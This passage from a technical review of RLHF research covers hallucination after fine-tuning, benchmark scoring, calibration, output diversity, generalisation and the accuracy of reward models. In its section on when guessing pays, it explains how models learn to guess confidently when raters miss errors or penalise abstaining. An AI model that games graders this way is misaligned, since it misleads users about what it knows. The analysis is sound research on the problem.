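When the team trained the model on unknown facts alone, it ended up correctly answering only 55.8% of the questions it had reliably got right before fine-tuning. The harm also spread to other kinds of question. For example, learning unfamiliar answers about where places are could make the model worse at questions about who founded a company. Gekhman and colleagues took this as support for the idea that the model learns to answer even when it hasn't learned the facts.

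But they also found that a model can learn to abstain by imitation, without reinforcement learning. They replaced the answers to the unknown examples with "I don't know" and trained again. The new model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Out of every 100 questions, it gave about 36 right answers and 22 wrong ones, compared with 43 and 57 for the model trained on the original answers. This method requires first finding out what the model knows, which Schulman and Goldberg thought the writers of examples could not do.

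A later study, *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026), disputes the mechanism. The team reproduced the effect with newer models, then taught a model to place imaginary locations in real countries. Some locations had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", a blend of Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random codes. If fine-tuning taught a general habit of guessing, both should have reduced accuracy by similar amounts. After a million new facts, accuracy on real places had fallen by 39 points with the realistic names and by no more than 4 with the codes. With 10,000 facts and four degrees of resemblance to real names, accuracy fell by 2.1, 3.8, 7.2 and 10.3 points, from the least to the most realistic names. The team concluded that new facts mostly overwrite old ones that the model represents similarly.

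This is good evidence about forgetting, but it doesn't refute Schulman's argument. Kaplan and colleagues counted as hallucinations only wrong answers to questions that the model had previously got right. Schulman was at least as concerned with questions that a model has never been able to answer, where it should say that it doesn't know. A model might also learn to guess when it sees a random code but not when it sees a real name.

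Kaplan and colleagues reduced the loss of accuracy on old facts from about 15 points to 2 by penalising the model for moving away from the outputs of an earlier version of itself, much as RLHF's KL penalty does. The model still learned nearly all the new facts. Limiting the total change in the parameters worked much less well. The KL penalty may therefore help to preserve facts during RLHF, though Kaplan and colleagues did not train any model on preferences.

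### When guessing pays

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why base models make factual errors for the reward to correct. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can learn one only if it appears in the training text. The share of facts that occur exactly once in a sample can be used to estimate how much the sample missed, a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text occur only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no mistakes.

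The result assumes that the model closely matches the statistics of its training text, which pretraining encourages. Further training can break that match. A model that answered from a fixed list and otherwise said "I don't know" would make no such errors. But common tests discourage saying "I don't know", because they give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. Even a guess with a 1% chance of being right scores higher on average than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining, while the tenth gave partial credit.

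They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t, and taking off t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. For a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 3 points. (The paper prints 2 for this case, but its formula gives 3.) If the model's chance of being right is p, the average score for answering is

p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3

This is above zero, the score for abstaining, only when p is above 75%.

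The calculation assumes that the grader catches every mistake. If human raters instead miss half of them and score them as right answers, a wrong answer gets 1 half the time and −3 half the time, or −1 on average. The average score for answering becomes p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, so guessing has a positive average score whenever p is above 50%. The threshold falls further as raters miss more mistakes.

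| Share of mistakes that raters miss | Average reward for a wrong answer | Confidence above which guessing pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −3 | 75% |
| 25% | −2 | 67% |
| 50% | −1 | 50% |
| 75% | 0 | 0% |

In Wen and colleagues' main reading experiment, evaluators approved about 65% of the trained model's wrong answers, which would put the threshold below 30%. A developer who knew that raters missed half of all mistakes could restore the 75% threshold by raising the penalty to 7. But raters miss some kinds of mistake more often than others, and the model would still gain by making those.

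Raters may also dislike abstentions. Hosking and colleagues found that refusing a reasonable request lowered an answer's rating more than a false statement did. If abstaining scores −1 instead of 0, guessing has the higher expected score whenever the model is more than 50% confident, even if raters catch every mistake. If they also miss half the mistakes, guessing has the higher expected score at any level of confidence.

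In ordinary RLHF, labellers compare answers rather than score them with a points system like this. An abstention beats a wrong answer only if they notice the error and would rather have no answer. The gap in reward between two answers reflects how consistently labellers choose one over the other, which may have little to do with how much harm the mistake would do. Schulman acknowledged much of this in his talk. According to The Decoder, he said that ranking answers gives too weak a signal about how much better one is than another, and that RLHF relies on "what's convincing, what sounds right". His argument shows that a suitable reward could teach a model when to abstain, but he did not claim that labellers' comparisons already supply one.

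### Opposite results on TruthfulQA

Much of the evidence on whether RLHF reduces false statements comes from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions. Misconceptions differ from errors about facts the model has not retained, such as a person's birthday, because the training text contains the false answer many times and usually the true one too. The model may therefore only need to learn which to give. Kalai and colleagues accept that later training reduces misconceptions, even though other hallucinations persist.

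TruthfulQA comes in two formats. In one, the model writes an answer, and a single falsehood makes the whole answer count as false. "I don't know" counts as truthful but uninformative, so a model could get a perfect score for truthfulness by declining every question. In the other format, the model chooses from a list and cannot abstain. Evans and colleagues used the largest GPT-3 to help filter the questions, and they expect it to do worse than other models of its size as a result. This may exaggerate InstructGPT's improvement over GPT-3, because almost any change to GPT-3 could improve its answers to questions chosen partly because it got them wrong.

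Scores for written answers also depend on the judge. The original automatic judge was a fine-tuned version of GPT-3 that OpenAI later withdrew. *LoFiT* (2024), a paper on fine-tuning, used GPT-4, and other researchers have had to find their own replacements. Scores from 2022 and 2024 may therefore not be comparable.

In OpenAI's report on GPT-4, the base model did only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA, but its score rose considerably after RLHF. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, found the opposite. They trained three Pythia models (1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters) and the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on about 100,000 of Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, first with SFT on the preferred answers and then with either PPO or DPO. Accuracy on TruthfulQA fell in every case, by 25% on average.

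That figure is probably a relative change rather than a loss of 25 percentage points. The same paper reports a 31% improvement on a test of moral judgement, where the error rate fell by less than 18 points, from 56.8% to about 39%. If the 25% is also relative, a model that had answered 40% of the TruthfulQA questions correctly would now answer 30% correctly.

Most of the fall came during SFT, before the models learned from any comparisons. This fits Schulman's worry about imitation, but a simpler explanation is that SFT trained the models to copy the preferred answers in Anthropic's data, and even those could be wrong.

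The two results differ in at least three other ways, one of which is model size. GPT-4 is far larger, and Bai and colleagues had found that RLHF lowered the benchmark scores of small models but not of larger ones. Li and colleagues expected similar trends in larger models, reasoning that size alone does not make a model more trustworthy. GPT-4's result is evidence against that expectation for truthfulness.

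The feedback also had different aims. Anthropic's crowdworkers compared answers for general helpfulness and harmlessness. OpenAI says it collected ChatGPT answers that users had flagged as false and gathered additional comparisons on them to train GPT-4's reward models. GPT-4 may therefore have improved because some of its feedback concerned facts, while the smaller models may have declined because little of theirs did.

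The third difference is the test format. Both studies had the models pick out the true statement from several, but Li and colleagues also required them to repeat it in full. One of their own examples asks whether more people are alive today or have died in the past, and three of the four options make the same false claim in different words. The model's reply gives the number of the true option followed by the text of a false one. Before training, between 91.8% and 100% of the models' replies followed the required format. The paper doesn't give the figures after training, so some of the lost accuracy may be due to replies in the wrong format.

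No one has properly tested these explanations by varying the size of the model, the feedback and the format separately. Developers often report hallucination rates for newer models in system cards, the documents released with them, but these rates don't isolate the effect of RLHF because the finished products have also had other training and may have access to a search engine.

### Confidence after RLHF

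After reinforcement learning, GPT-4 was more truthful on TruthfulQA but less well calibrated. OpenAI measured calibration on multiple-choice questions by comparing the probability the model gave an answer with how often answers given that probability were right. A chart that Kalai and colleagues reprint shows an average gap of 0.7 percentage points before reinforcement learning and 7.4 points afterwards.

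Pretraining encourages good calibration because its loss, −log p, is lowest on average when the model's probabilities match the true frequencies. Reinforcement learning has a different optimum. Suppose a question has two possible answers and, given the evidence available to the model, A is right 70% of the time and B 30%. A model that answers A 70% of the time and B 30% will be right 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). Always answering A raises this to 70%. The reward therefore pushes the model's probability of answering A towards 100%, although A is no more likely to be true than before.

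The KL penalty limits the shift. In the exact solution to the RLHF objective, each answer's odds grow with e^(r/β), where r is the answer's average reward and β is the strength of the penalty. If the average rewards are 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B, and β is 0.2, the odds of A rise by a factor of e², from 7:3 to about 17:1, which gives A a probability of about 95%. A is still the model's best guess, so its score on a test that counts only right answers would not fall. This may be why GPT-4's average score on multiple-choice exams barely changed after RLHF.

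Most users never see these internal probabilities, so it matters more to them whether the model's wording conveys the right amount of doubt. Internal calibration doesn't determine the wording, since a model can write "I'm about 70% sure" when its probabilities are poorly calibrated, or never express doubt when they are well calibrated. Raters like assertive answers, which is a reason to expect that ordinary RLHF will not correct the wording by itself.

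*Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024) reports training aimed directly at the wording. The reward depended on how well a reader of the answer could forecast the answers to related questions, scored with a proper scoring rule, which gives the best average score for stating the true probability. A simple rule of this kind uses the square of the error as the penalty. If a claim has a 60% chance of being true, the average penalty is 0.24 for a forecast of 60% and 0.40 for a forecast of 100%. Reinforcement learning on this kind of reward improved the calibration of long answers from Llama 2 7B, with comparable or better accuracy. The method needs questions with known answers, so the reward is based on facts rather than anyone's preference.

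### Rewards that favour abstaining

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) came close to testing Goldberg's proposal. Its reward is 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, so guessing has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the model is more than 50% confident. The training algorithm samples a group of answers to each question and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. Abstaining therefore becomes more likely when the group contains only mistakes and abstentions, and less likely when right answers outnumber wrong ones, because an abstention then scores below the average.

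The team compared this with several other kinds of training. The table gives Llama 3.1 8B's average results over four question-answering benchmarks, answering from memory. In the third row, the model was trained to imitate the correct answers, but to say "I don't know" to any question it had failed in all of 256 attempts. In the fifth row, the reward was 1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else.

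| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond Meta's own | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| SFT on correct answers | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0.0% |
| SFT with "I don't know" | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% |
| RLHF | 20.7% | 57.8% | 21.5% |
| Reward for right answers only | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
| TruthRL | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

Training the model to imitate correct answers made it wrong more often, as Schulman predicted. Rewarding only correct answers produced the most correct answers, but the model stopped abstaining, as expected when a guess can earn a reward but an abstention can't.

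Comparing the third and last rows is the most useful for the argument. Both models abstained on nearly half the questions, but TruthRL gave 11 more right answers per hundred and 13 fewer wrong ones. Imitation had taught the model to say "I don't know", but training with the reward made it much better at judging when to say it, which is the distinction Schulman drew in his talk. The result was similar for a model from Alibaba's Qwen family, where TruthRL gave nearly twice as many right answers as the model that had imitated "I don't know", with only slightly more wrong ones.

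RLHF had a much smaller effect. Compared with no extra training, it changed the share of wrong answers by between −4.5 and +4.7 percentage points across the two models, with and without retrieved documents. The developers had already post-trained both models, so these figures show only the effect of a further round of RLHF. Still, they suggest that the benefit in TruthRL came from checking answers against known facts, a reward that used no human comparisons of answers.

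Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, automatically ranked a model's long answers by estimated factual accuracy. One version checked each claim against reference texts, and another measured how consistently the model answered the same question when asked repeatedly. They then trained the model on the rankings with DPO. Compared with Llama 2 Chat, which Meta had trained with RLHF, their 7-billion-parameter model had a 58% lower rate of factual errors in biographies and a 40% lower rate in answers to medical questions. The training resembled RLHF, but again the labels did not come from people.

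Human labels can also reduce factual errors when they mark where the errors are. In *RLHF-V* (2023), Yu and colleagues had people correct the parts of a model's image descriptions that didn't match the picture, instead of choosing between two descriptions. Training on about 1,400 such corrections lowered the model's hallucination rate by 34.8%. A correction identifies the wrong words, whereas a choice between two long answers doesn't show which of their many differences mattered. People could also see the picture, so they could spot the mistakes.

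### Errors of omission

Avoiding false statements can mean leaving out true ones. Per hundred questions, TruthRL gave 5.7 fewer right answers and 42.8 fewer wrong ones than the model rewarded only for right answers. When the models could consult retrieved documents, it gave 7.8 fewer right answers and 28.9 fewer wrong ones. Most people would accept that trade-off from a medical assistant, though perhaps not from a quiz partner. Some of the missing right answers would also have been lucky guesses, which users would have had no good reason to trust.

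Users are less likely to notice an omission from a long answer than a model declining to answer, and tests with short factual answers cannot detect such omissions. The best evidence that RLHF helps comes from Stiennon and colleagues' study of Reddit post summaries, where its clearest advantage over SFT was in coverage of the important points. The labellers could check each summary against the whole post, but someone who asks an open question about a medicine has no source text showing what the answer should have mentioned.

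In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) used a separate reward to discourage omissions. A model rewarded only for avoiding false statements could improve its score by saying less. People marked irrelevant or false passages in long answers and noted missing information, with reference passages that made both falsehoods and gaps easier to find. Separate reward models learned from each kind of label, and training on the combination worked better than training on overall preferences. The separate rewards also let a developer decide how much completeness to give up for accuracy.

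## Whether the gains hold on unfamiliar tasks

Most tests of RLHF use prompts much like those in the training data, but people ask chat models for things developers didn't plan for. Evidence that the gains carry over to unfamiliar tasks is limited so far. It includes a few published examples of InstructGPT handling code and other languages, and Stiennon and colleagues' test of Reddit-trained models on news articles.

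A model with a small generalisation gap can still do worse on unfamiliar problems. The gap is meant to show how much of what a model learned in training is tied to the training examples, but it is a crude measure even of that. For example, a model that scores 60 on familiar problems and 50 on unfamiliar ones has a larger gap than one that scores 45 and 38, but the two keep almost the same share of their scores (83% and 84%).

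### From Reddit to news, and from one instruction to several

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct test, comparing SFT, RLHF and best-of-16, all built on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. Best-of-16 uses the reward model without reinforcement learning, so the comparison separates the effect of the reward model from that of reinforcement learning.

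For summarisation, the team trained models on Stiennon and colleagues' Reddit posts and human comparisons, then tested them on other Reddit posts and on news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. For instruction following, the team used models that another group had already trained on human preferences. The familiar test used new instructions generated in the same way as the training set. One unfamiliar test was AlpacaEval, a set of instructions from several public sources. The team built the other from instructions that each combined several connected steps, such as summarising the history of the Cold War, explaining its outcome and discussing its significance today.

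GPT-4 judged each answer against a reference answer. RLHF had a higher win rate than SFT on all five test sets, familiar and unfamiliar. But the win rates of all three methods fell by about the same amount when the test moved from Reddit to news, and the same was true of the move to AlpacaEval. RLHF's win rate fell clearly less than SFT's only on the multi-step instructions.

The size of a gap also depends on the references. If the news references were harder to beat, a model's win rate would fall on news even if its summaries were just as good. Kirk and colleagues also compared two models' answers directly, which avoids this problem. The win rates of RLHF and best-of-16 against SFT were about 3.5 points higher on AlpacaEval than on the familiar instructions, which suggests a small advantage in generalisation that the gaps did not show.

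The result on multi-step instructions is the best evidence that RLHF helps most when tasks differ greatly from the training tasks, but answer length may explain part of it. RLHF models tend to write longer answers, which are more likely to cover every step, and GPT-4 tends to score longer answers higher even when they are no better. The experiment did not correct for length.

GPT-4 may also be an unreliable judge of news summaries. It agreed with Stiennon and colleagues' labellers on 65.5% of news comparisons, about as often as the labellers agreed with one another. But people who judged the new models' summaries of 25 articles gave RLHF and SFT the same 30% win rate against the references, while GPT-4 gave RLHF 24% and SFT 8%. With so few articles, each figure is uncertain by well over ten points either way, so the tie does not overturn the main result. The ratings from Stiennon and colleagues'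 labellers, who placed RLHF well above SFT on news, are stronger evidence.

### The reward model travelled well

Best-of-16 beat both RLHF and SFT at summarising Reddit posts and news. The reward model predicted human choices with 75.8% accuracy on Reddit and 71.6% on news. But people also agree with one another less often about news summaries, which lowers the accuracy any model could reach, so the reward model may have lost almost none of its ability to choose well. The performance of best-of-16 also fell by the same amount from Reddit to news as that of SFT alone. It should have fallen further if the reward model had become worse at choosing and the SFT model worse at writing.

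It was mainly the ability to recognise a good summary that carried over to news, and best-of-16 made better use of it than RLHF did. On instruction-following tasks, RLHF beat best-of-16 on every test set. Kirk and colleagues did not investigate why the order reversed. The training procedures differed between the tasks, so the tasks themselves may not be the cause.

The team repeated the summarisation experiment with smaller differences between the training and test posts, using five models from Meta's OPT family with between 125 million and 6.7 billion parameters. They trained on short posts and tested on long ones, trained on less positive posts and tested on more positive ones, and trained on posts about relationships and tested on the rest. At the largest size, best-of-N came first, RLHF second and SFT last in all three tests. But the judge was another reward model trained on the same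 collection of comparisons, which probably favoured the two methods that use a reward model.

Kirk and colleagues mention two possible reasons for RLHF's advantage on unfamiliar inputs. One is Goldberg's argument that imitation can train a model to state things it does not know. The other, from research on imitation in simpler settings, is that reinforcement learning gives a model constant practice at continuing from its own mistakes, which copying examples never does. Neither explanation has been properly tested in RLHF. The choice of method may also matter less than how a developer adapts the model to the new domain. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) report in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* that the adaptation strategy had more effect than the preference-training objective in another of their studies.

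### The price in variety

RLHF models give similar outputs when they are given the same prompt repeatedly. Kirk and colleagues drew 16 summaries of each of 500 posts and measured how much they differed. One score counted distinct word sequences, and another used a language model to compare meanings, with 0 for summaries that all mean the same. The RLHF model's summaries were much less varied than the SFT model's on both scores. In the largest OPT model, the score for variety in meaning was 0.45 after SFT and 0.06 after RLHF. A third score, based on whether the summaries contradicted each other, showed no meaningful difference for LLaMA.

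They also tested for mode collapse, in which an RLHF model drifts towards one style or subject whatever the prompt. They took one summary of each post and measured how much the summaries differed from each other. RLHF reduced this variety too, but only slightly. The effect faded as the OPT models got larger. The score for variety in meaning was 0.63 after RLHF and 0.73 after SFT at 125 million parameters, but 0.73 after both at 6.7 billion. The evidence that RLHF causes repetition on a single prompt is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it causes sameness across prompts. On the instruction-following task, the team found no meaningful differences in either kind of variety, perhaps because the measures suit short texts.

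Kirk and colleagues found that a stronger KL penalty made summaries less varied, even though it should hold the model closer to the more varied SFT model. They tried penalty coefficients (β) from 0.01 to 1.0, and higher values also made the summaries worse, as expected.

This is the opposite of what the theory predicts. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) uses the exact solution to the RLHF objective to explain the loss of variety, with two synonyms as an example. Suppose the starting model uses both words equally and 55% of people prefer the first. If choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, the ideal RLHF model multiplies the odds of the first word by (0.55/0.45)^(1/β). With β at 0.05, that is about 55, so the model uses the first word 98% of the time even though people only slightly prefer it. With β at 1, it uses that word 55% of the time, matching people's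 preferences. A higher β should therefore restore variety. Kirk and colleagues' result suggests that their training ended up some way from the ideal solution.

Training could go wrong by reinforcing whatever the model already says most. Suppose two answers are equally good, and the model gives one 60% of the time and the other 40%. It will sample the first answer 1.5 times as often as the second, so training reinforces it more and its lead grows. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising average reward produces this kind of collapse by itself, even with careful tuning. It proposes scaling each reward by the inverse of the answer's probability, so that common answers lose their advantage.

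Another proposed fix is to split the KL penalty into two parts and weight them separately. One part discourages text to which the starting model assigns low probability, and the other encourages variety. A developer can then increase variety without also making the trained model imitate the starting model more closely. Too much weight on variety would bring back unlikely and often bad text, so this fix also needs tuning.

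### How much of the loss matters

In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) counted variety only among usable outputs, because variety is worth little if it comes from bad answers. They gave models 108 open-ended programming tasks. Each task described an input and let the model decide what the program should do with it. Each model wrote 32 programs per task. A program was usable if it ran without errors on every test input, and two programs counted as different if they gave different outputs.

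On this measure, models trained on preferences or with reinforcement learning were more varied than SFT models, though the difference between DPO and SFT alone was not statistically significant. When Shypula and colleagues compared only working programs, the SFT models were more varied. To see how both results can hold, suppose an SFT model and a tuned model each write 32 programs. If 12 of the SFT model's programs work and 10 of those do different things, while 24 of the tuned model's programs work and 15 of those do different things, the tuned model has more repetition among its working programs but still gives the user five more distinct working programs.

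They reached a similar conclusion about stories written for 100 prompts, but this result is weaker because GPT-4.1 mini scored both the stories' quality and similarity, and the measure multiplied the two. If its quality scores are biased towards the style of tuned models, the measure will also rate those models as more varied. On similarity alone, the tuned models' stories were much more alike.

Karouzos and colleagues studied when the variety disappears during training. They used Olmo 3, an open family of 7-billion-parameter models whose developers released a copy after each stage. The Think models learn to reason at length before answering, the Instruct models answer directly, and the RL-Zero models skip SFT and preference training. The table shows how much of the base model's variety in meaning remained after each stage, averaged over 15 tasks.

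| Models | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | 93% |

The Think models lost 62% of the base model's variety during SFT and changed little afterwards. Their SFT examples came from two other language models, while the Instruct examples came from a wider range of sources. SFT copies the variety of its examples, which may also explain why it looked so much better in Kirk and colleagues' experiment, where the examples were summaries by many thousands of Reddit users. The comparison between the Think and Instruct models is imperfect because the Instruct models began as a copy of the Think model after SFT.

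RL-Zero's 93% is weak evidence for reinforcement learning, because the training had changed these models much less. They answered between 50% and 61% of GSM8K's school mathematics problems correctly, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for the final Think model. None of the Olmo 3 results tests RLHF in the strict sense, since the reinforcement learning used verifiable rewards and human labellers did not produce the preference pairs.

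Karouzos and colleagues also measured how much of the loss of variety remained when they counted only correct answers. The share was 83% on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, 57% to 64% on mathematics, and under 10% on HumanEval, a programming test. Nearly all the variety lost on HumanEval was therefore among incorrect answers. They could not run this check on stories, which have no correct answers. Variety in the stories fell by 63%, although a GPT-4.1 mini judge preferred the final models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time.

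Whether the loss matters therefore depends on how the model is used. It does no harm to someone who wants one summary, but it reduces the benefit of sampling many answers and taking the most common one. On GSM8K, taking the most common of 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy by 24 points and the Think model's by 0.4, though the Think model was still far ahead. The loss is most worrying on questions of value, where a model with a narrow range of answers may keep giving one side of a real disagreement.

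The loss of variety may also be reversible. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that models can be too varied or too uniform, depending on the model and the data, and that further SFT can bring them closer to a target in either case. A developer would need examples with the right amount of variety and would have to check that the extra training did not undo the gains from feedback.

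### What a mathematical guarantee covers

Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, proved a bound on how much a model loses by training on a limited number of prompts. With n training prompts, and leaving out logarithmic factors, the trained model's average score falls short of the ideal model's by at most

constant / √n

The score is the RLHF objective, reward minus KL penalty. If the bound on the shortfall were 0.4 with 1,000 prompts, it would be 0.2 with 4,000 and 0.04 with 100,000.

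The proof relies on algorithmic stability, which means that replacing one of the n training prompts and training again barely changes the model's score on any possible prompt. A stable model cannot have done well merely by memorising its training prompts, so its average score on them must be close to its average on new ones. Li and colleagues show that the effect of replacing one prompt shrinks roughly as 1/√n.

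The result needs strong assumptions. The first is that the true reward is linear, a weighted sum of fixed features of the prompt and answer:

r(x, y) = θ₁φ₁(x, y) + θ₂φ₂(x, y) + … + θ_dφ_d(x, y)

Each φ measures one feature, and each θ is that feature's weight. The model has a matching form, so training means finding the weights. The second assumption, feature coverage, is that the features of any prompt and answer are almost entirely a combination of those explored in training, with a leftover part that shrinks at least as fast as 1/n.

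The theorem depends on feature coverage, which unfamiliar tasks may lack. Suppose a good news summary must attribute quotations to the right people, but none of the Reddit posts in training contains a quotation. The training data then carries no information about how much weight to give that feature, and another million such posts would not add any. The bound averages over prompts from the same source as the training prompts, so it implies that a model trained on enough Reddit posts will do nearly as well on other Reddit posts. This is generalisation to new samples. Going from Reddit to news requires generalisation to a new kind of task, which the theorem covers only if one assumes that the old task already contained everything relevant to the new one.

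The analysis also assumes the true reward is known, so it leaves out the errors of a reward model fitted to people's choices. Those errors cause overoptimisation and much of the sycophancy. Ordinary training methods need many steps to reach the guaranteed 1/√n rate. Gradient ascent on all the prompts at once needs about n² steps, and the version that uses one prompt at a time needs about n⁴. With 10,000 prompts, that is 100 million steps for the first method and 10 quadrillion for the second. Li and colleagues tested the predicted rates only in small simulations, and the results agreed with the predictions.

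### Does reinforcement learning generalise better than imitation?

There is a wider dispute about reinforcement learning in general, but most of the experiments in it use automatic rewards, so they provide little evidence about human feedback.

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) tested models on two tasks after changing the rules or the images used in training. In the first, a model had to combine the values of four playing cards to make 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, and the prompt included the new values. In the second, a model had to find its way through city streets. It trained with compass directions such as "northeast" and was tested with relative ones such as "slightly left". For the image changes, models trained on black cards were tested on red ones, and models trained on New York were tested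 on other cities.

All the models started from the same SFT version of Llama 3.2 Vision 11B. The team then used equal computing power to train them further with either more SFT or reinforcement learning, in which a program checked the answers. The table shows the success rate on the unfamiliar version of each task, except in the tests with relative directions, where it shows the percentage of individual steps that were right.

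| Change from training | Start | After reinforcement learning | After more SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards in text, new values | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
| Cards in images, new values | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
| Navigation in text, relative directions | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
| Navigation with images, relative directions | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 |
| Cards in images, new colour | 23.6 | 41.2 | 13.7 |
| Navigation with images, new cities | 16.7 | 77.8 | 11.1 |

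Reinforcement learning helped and SFT hurt in every row. Under changed rules, though, the harm from SFT was often larger than the benefit of reinforcement learning, which added only three or four points on the card game. The model could also revise its answer after the checking program responded, and the improvement on unfamiliar card values was 6 points with ten rounds of checking but only half a point with one. Some SFT was necessary because the base model otherwise rambled and never earned a reward to learn from, but reinforcement learning could not repair the damage from too much SFT.

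A fall from 80.8% to 1.3% is suspicious, because a model is unlikely to lose the ability to navigate. In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) reproduced the collapse on the card game and on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, and found a simpler cause. When they gave the models new instructions but marked the answers by the old rules, the models succeeded 90% to 93% of the time on Sokoban. The models could still solve the puzzles, but they followed the old rules regardless of the instructions, which had been identical in every training example.

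Lin and colleagues' remedy was to vary the instructions during training. They also tried examples with worked reasoning instead of bare answers. The table shows success rates for Llama 3.1 8B on the card game.

| Training | Familiar game | Face cards worth 5 | Face cards worth 11, 12, 13 | Numbers from 14 to 19 | Five cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers | 71% | 0% | 0% | 2% | 1% |
| SFT with varied prompts | 82% | 64% | 6% | 4% | 0% |
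| SFT with worked reasoning | 96% | 91% | 86% | 80% | 18% |
| SFT with both | 97% | 93% | 89% | 82% | 23% |
| Reinforcement learning | 92% | 87% | 76% | 65% | 37% |

With both varied prompts and worked reasoning, SFT matched or beat reinforcement learning on every test except the one with five cards. In Chu and colleagues' test version of the game, where face cards were worth 11, 12 and 13, varied prompts alone barely helped, and most of the improvement came from the worked reasoning. Fixed instructions therefore explain only part of the original result.

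The reply is less damaging to reinforcement learning than its title suggests. The worked reasoning came from another model, Qwen3-8B, which Lin and colleagues had first trained on each task by reinforcement learning, and they kept only its correct answers. The experiment shows that a model can learn by imitation what another model discovered through trial and error, which is useful, but the discovery still came from reinforcement learning. Their reinforcement learning was also weak in places. On Sokoban, Llama reached only 43% on the familiar puzzles after this training, so its poor results on unfamiliar ones provide little evidence about generalisation.

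*Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) also offers an explanation based on the data, for models that handle both images and text, and proposes filtering the SFT examples to narrow the gap. If this is right, part of the advantage of reinforcement learning comes from how well it selects its own examples, and a developer who chooses examples carefully can get much of the same benefit.

### Forgetting

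To do well on unfamiliar tasks, a model must also keep the abilities it had before. According to Lin and colleagues' summary, *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that SFT on a new task causes more forgetting than reinforcement learning. Models forgot more when training had moved their outputs further from those of the starting model, and reinforcement learning moved them less.

The likely reason is that reinforcement learning can only reward answers the model already gives. Suppose a question has two correct answers, and the model gives one 30% of the time and the other 0.1% of the time. Reinforcement learning will usually settle on the common one, and a model that always gives that answer has a KL divergence from the original model of log(1/0.3), or about 1.2. If the SFT examples contain the rare one instead, a model that learns to always give it has a divergence of about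 6.9. Both models are equally correct, but SFT has changed the original model much more.

Distance from the starting model does not seem to be the whole explanation, because limiting it during SFT has had mixed results. Lin and colleagues tried a KL penalty and a limit on parameter changes. Both helped with new instructions, but less than varied prompts did, and they sometimes lowered performance on the original task. Kaplan and colleagues had more success with a similar penalty when the aim was to preserve facts.

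RLHF is an exception to the rule that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than SFT. In the InstructGPT experiment, RLHF without the pretraining mix lowered the score on SQuAD by about twice as much as SFT had. The KL penalty did not prevent this, because a model can stay close to its starting point on customers' prompts and still change a great deal on tasks those prompts don't cover.

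## Where trained behaviour stops carrying over

Trained behaviour can fail to carry over to a new setting in two ways. The reward model may score the new kind of answer wrongly, so that training rewards the wrong thing. Or the reward model may score answers accurately, but the language model learns to behave well only on prompts like those it was trained on. The first failure is easier to measure, because researchers can test a reward model on pairs of answers without using it to train a language model.

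### New wording

In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) ran an early test on a public reward model trained on Stiennon and colleagues' English summaries. They translated the posts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German. The reward model picked the summary people preferred 72.3% of the time in English, 70.3% with only the posts translated, 65.7% with only the summaries translated, and 64.4% with both translated. Guessing gives 50%, so translating only the summaries removed about 30% of the model's advantage over guessing. The model also became more overconfident.

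When the team replaced words in the posts at random, the reward model's accuracy fell less than they expected, even after the posts had become complete nonsense. The model was probably judging the summaries largely without reference to the posts, so the small effect of translating the posts may not show that it generalises well. Judging the text alone can work for summaries, where bad writing is easy to see, but not where the same answer suits one request and is wrong for another.

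*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) is a benchmark that tests whether reward models pick the answer whose style suits the prompt. For each of 1,097 tasks, language models wrote four answers in different styles and then four prompts, each suited to one of the answers. When the task was to define armed robbery, a terse, formal answer suited a request for a legal definition, and a long, casual one suited a workshop for teenagers. A reward model that ignored the prompt would pick the same answer for all four prompts and be right 25% of the time. The best of the 24 systems tested was right 49.3% of the time.

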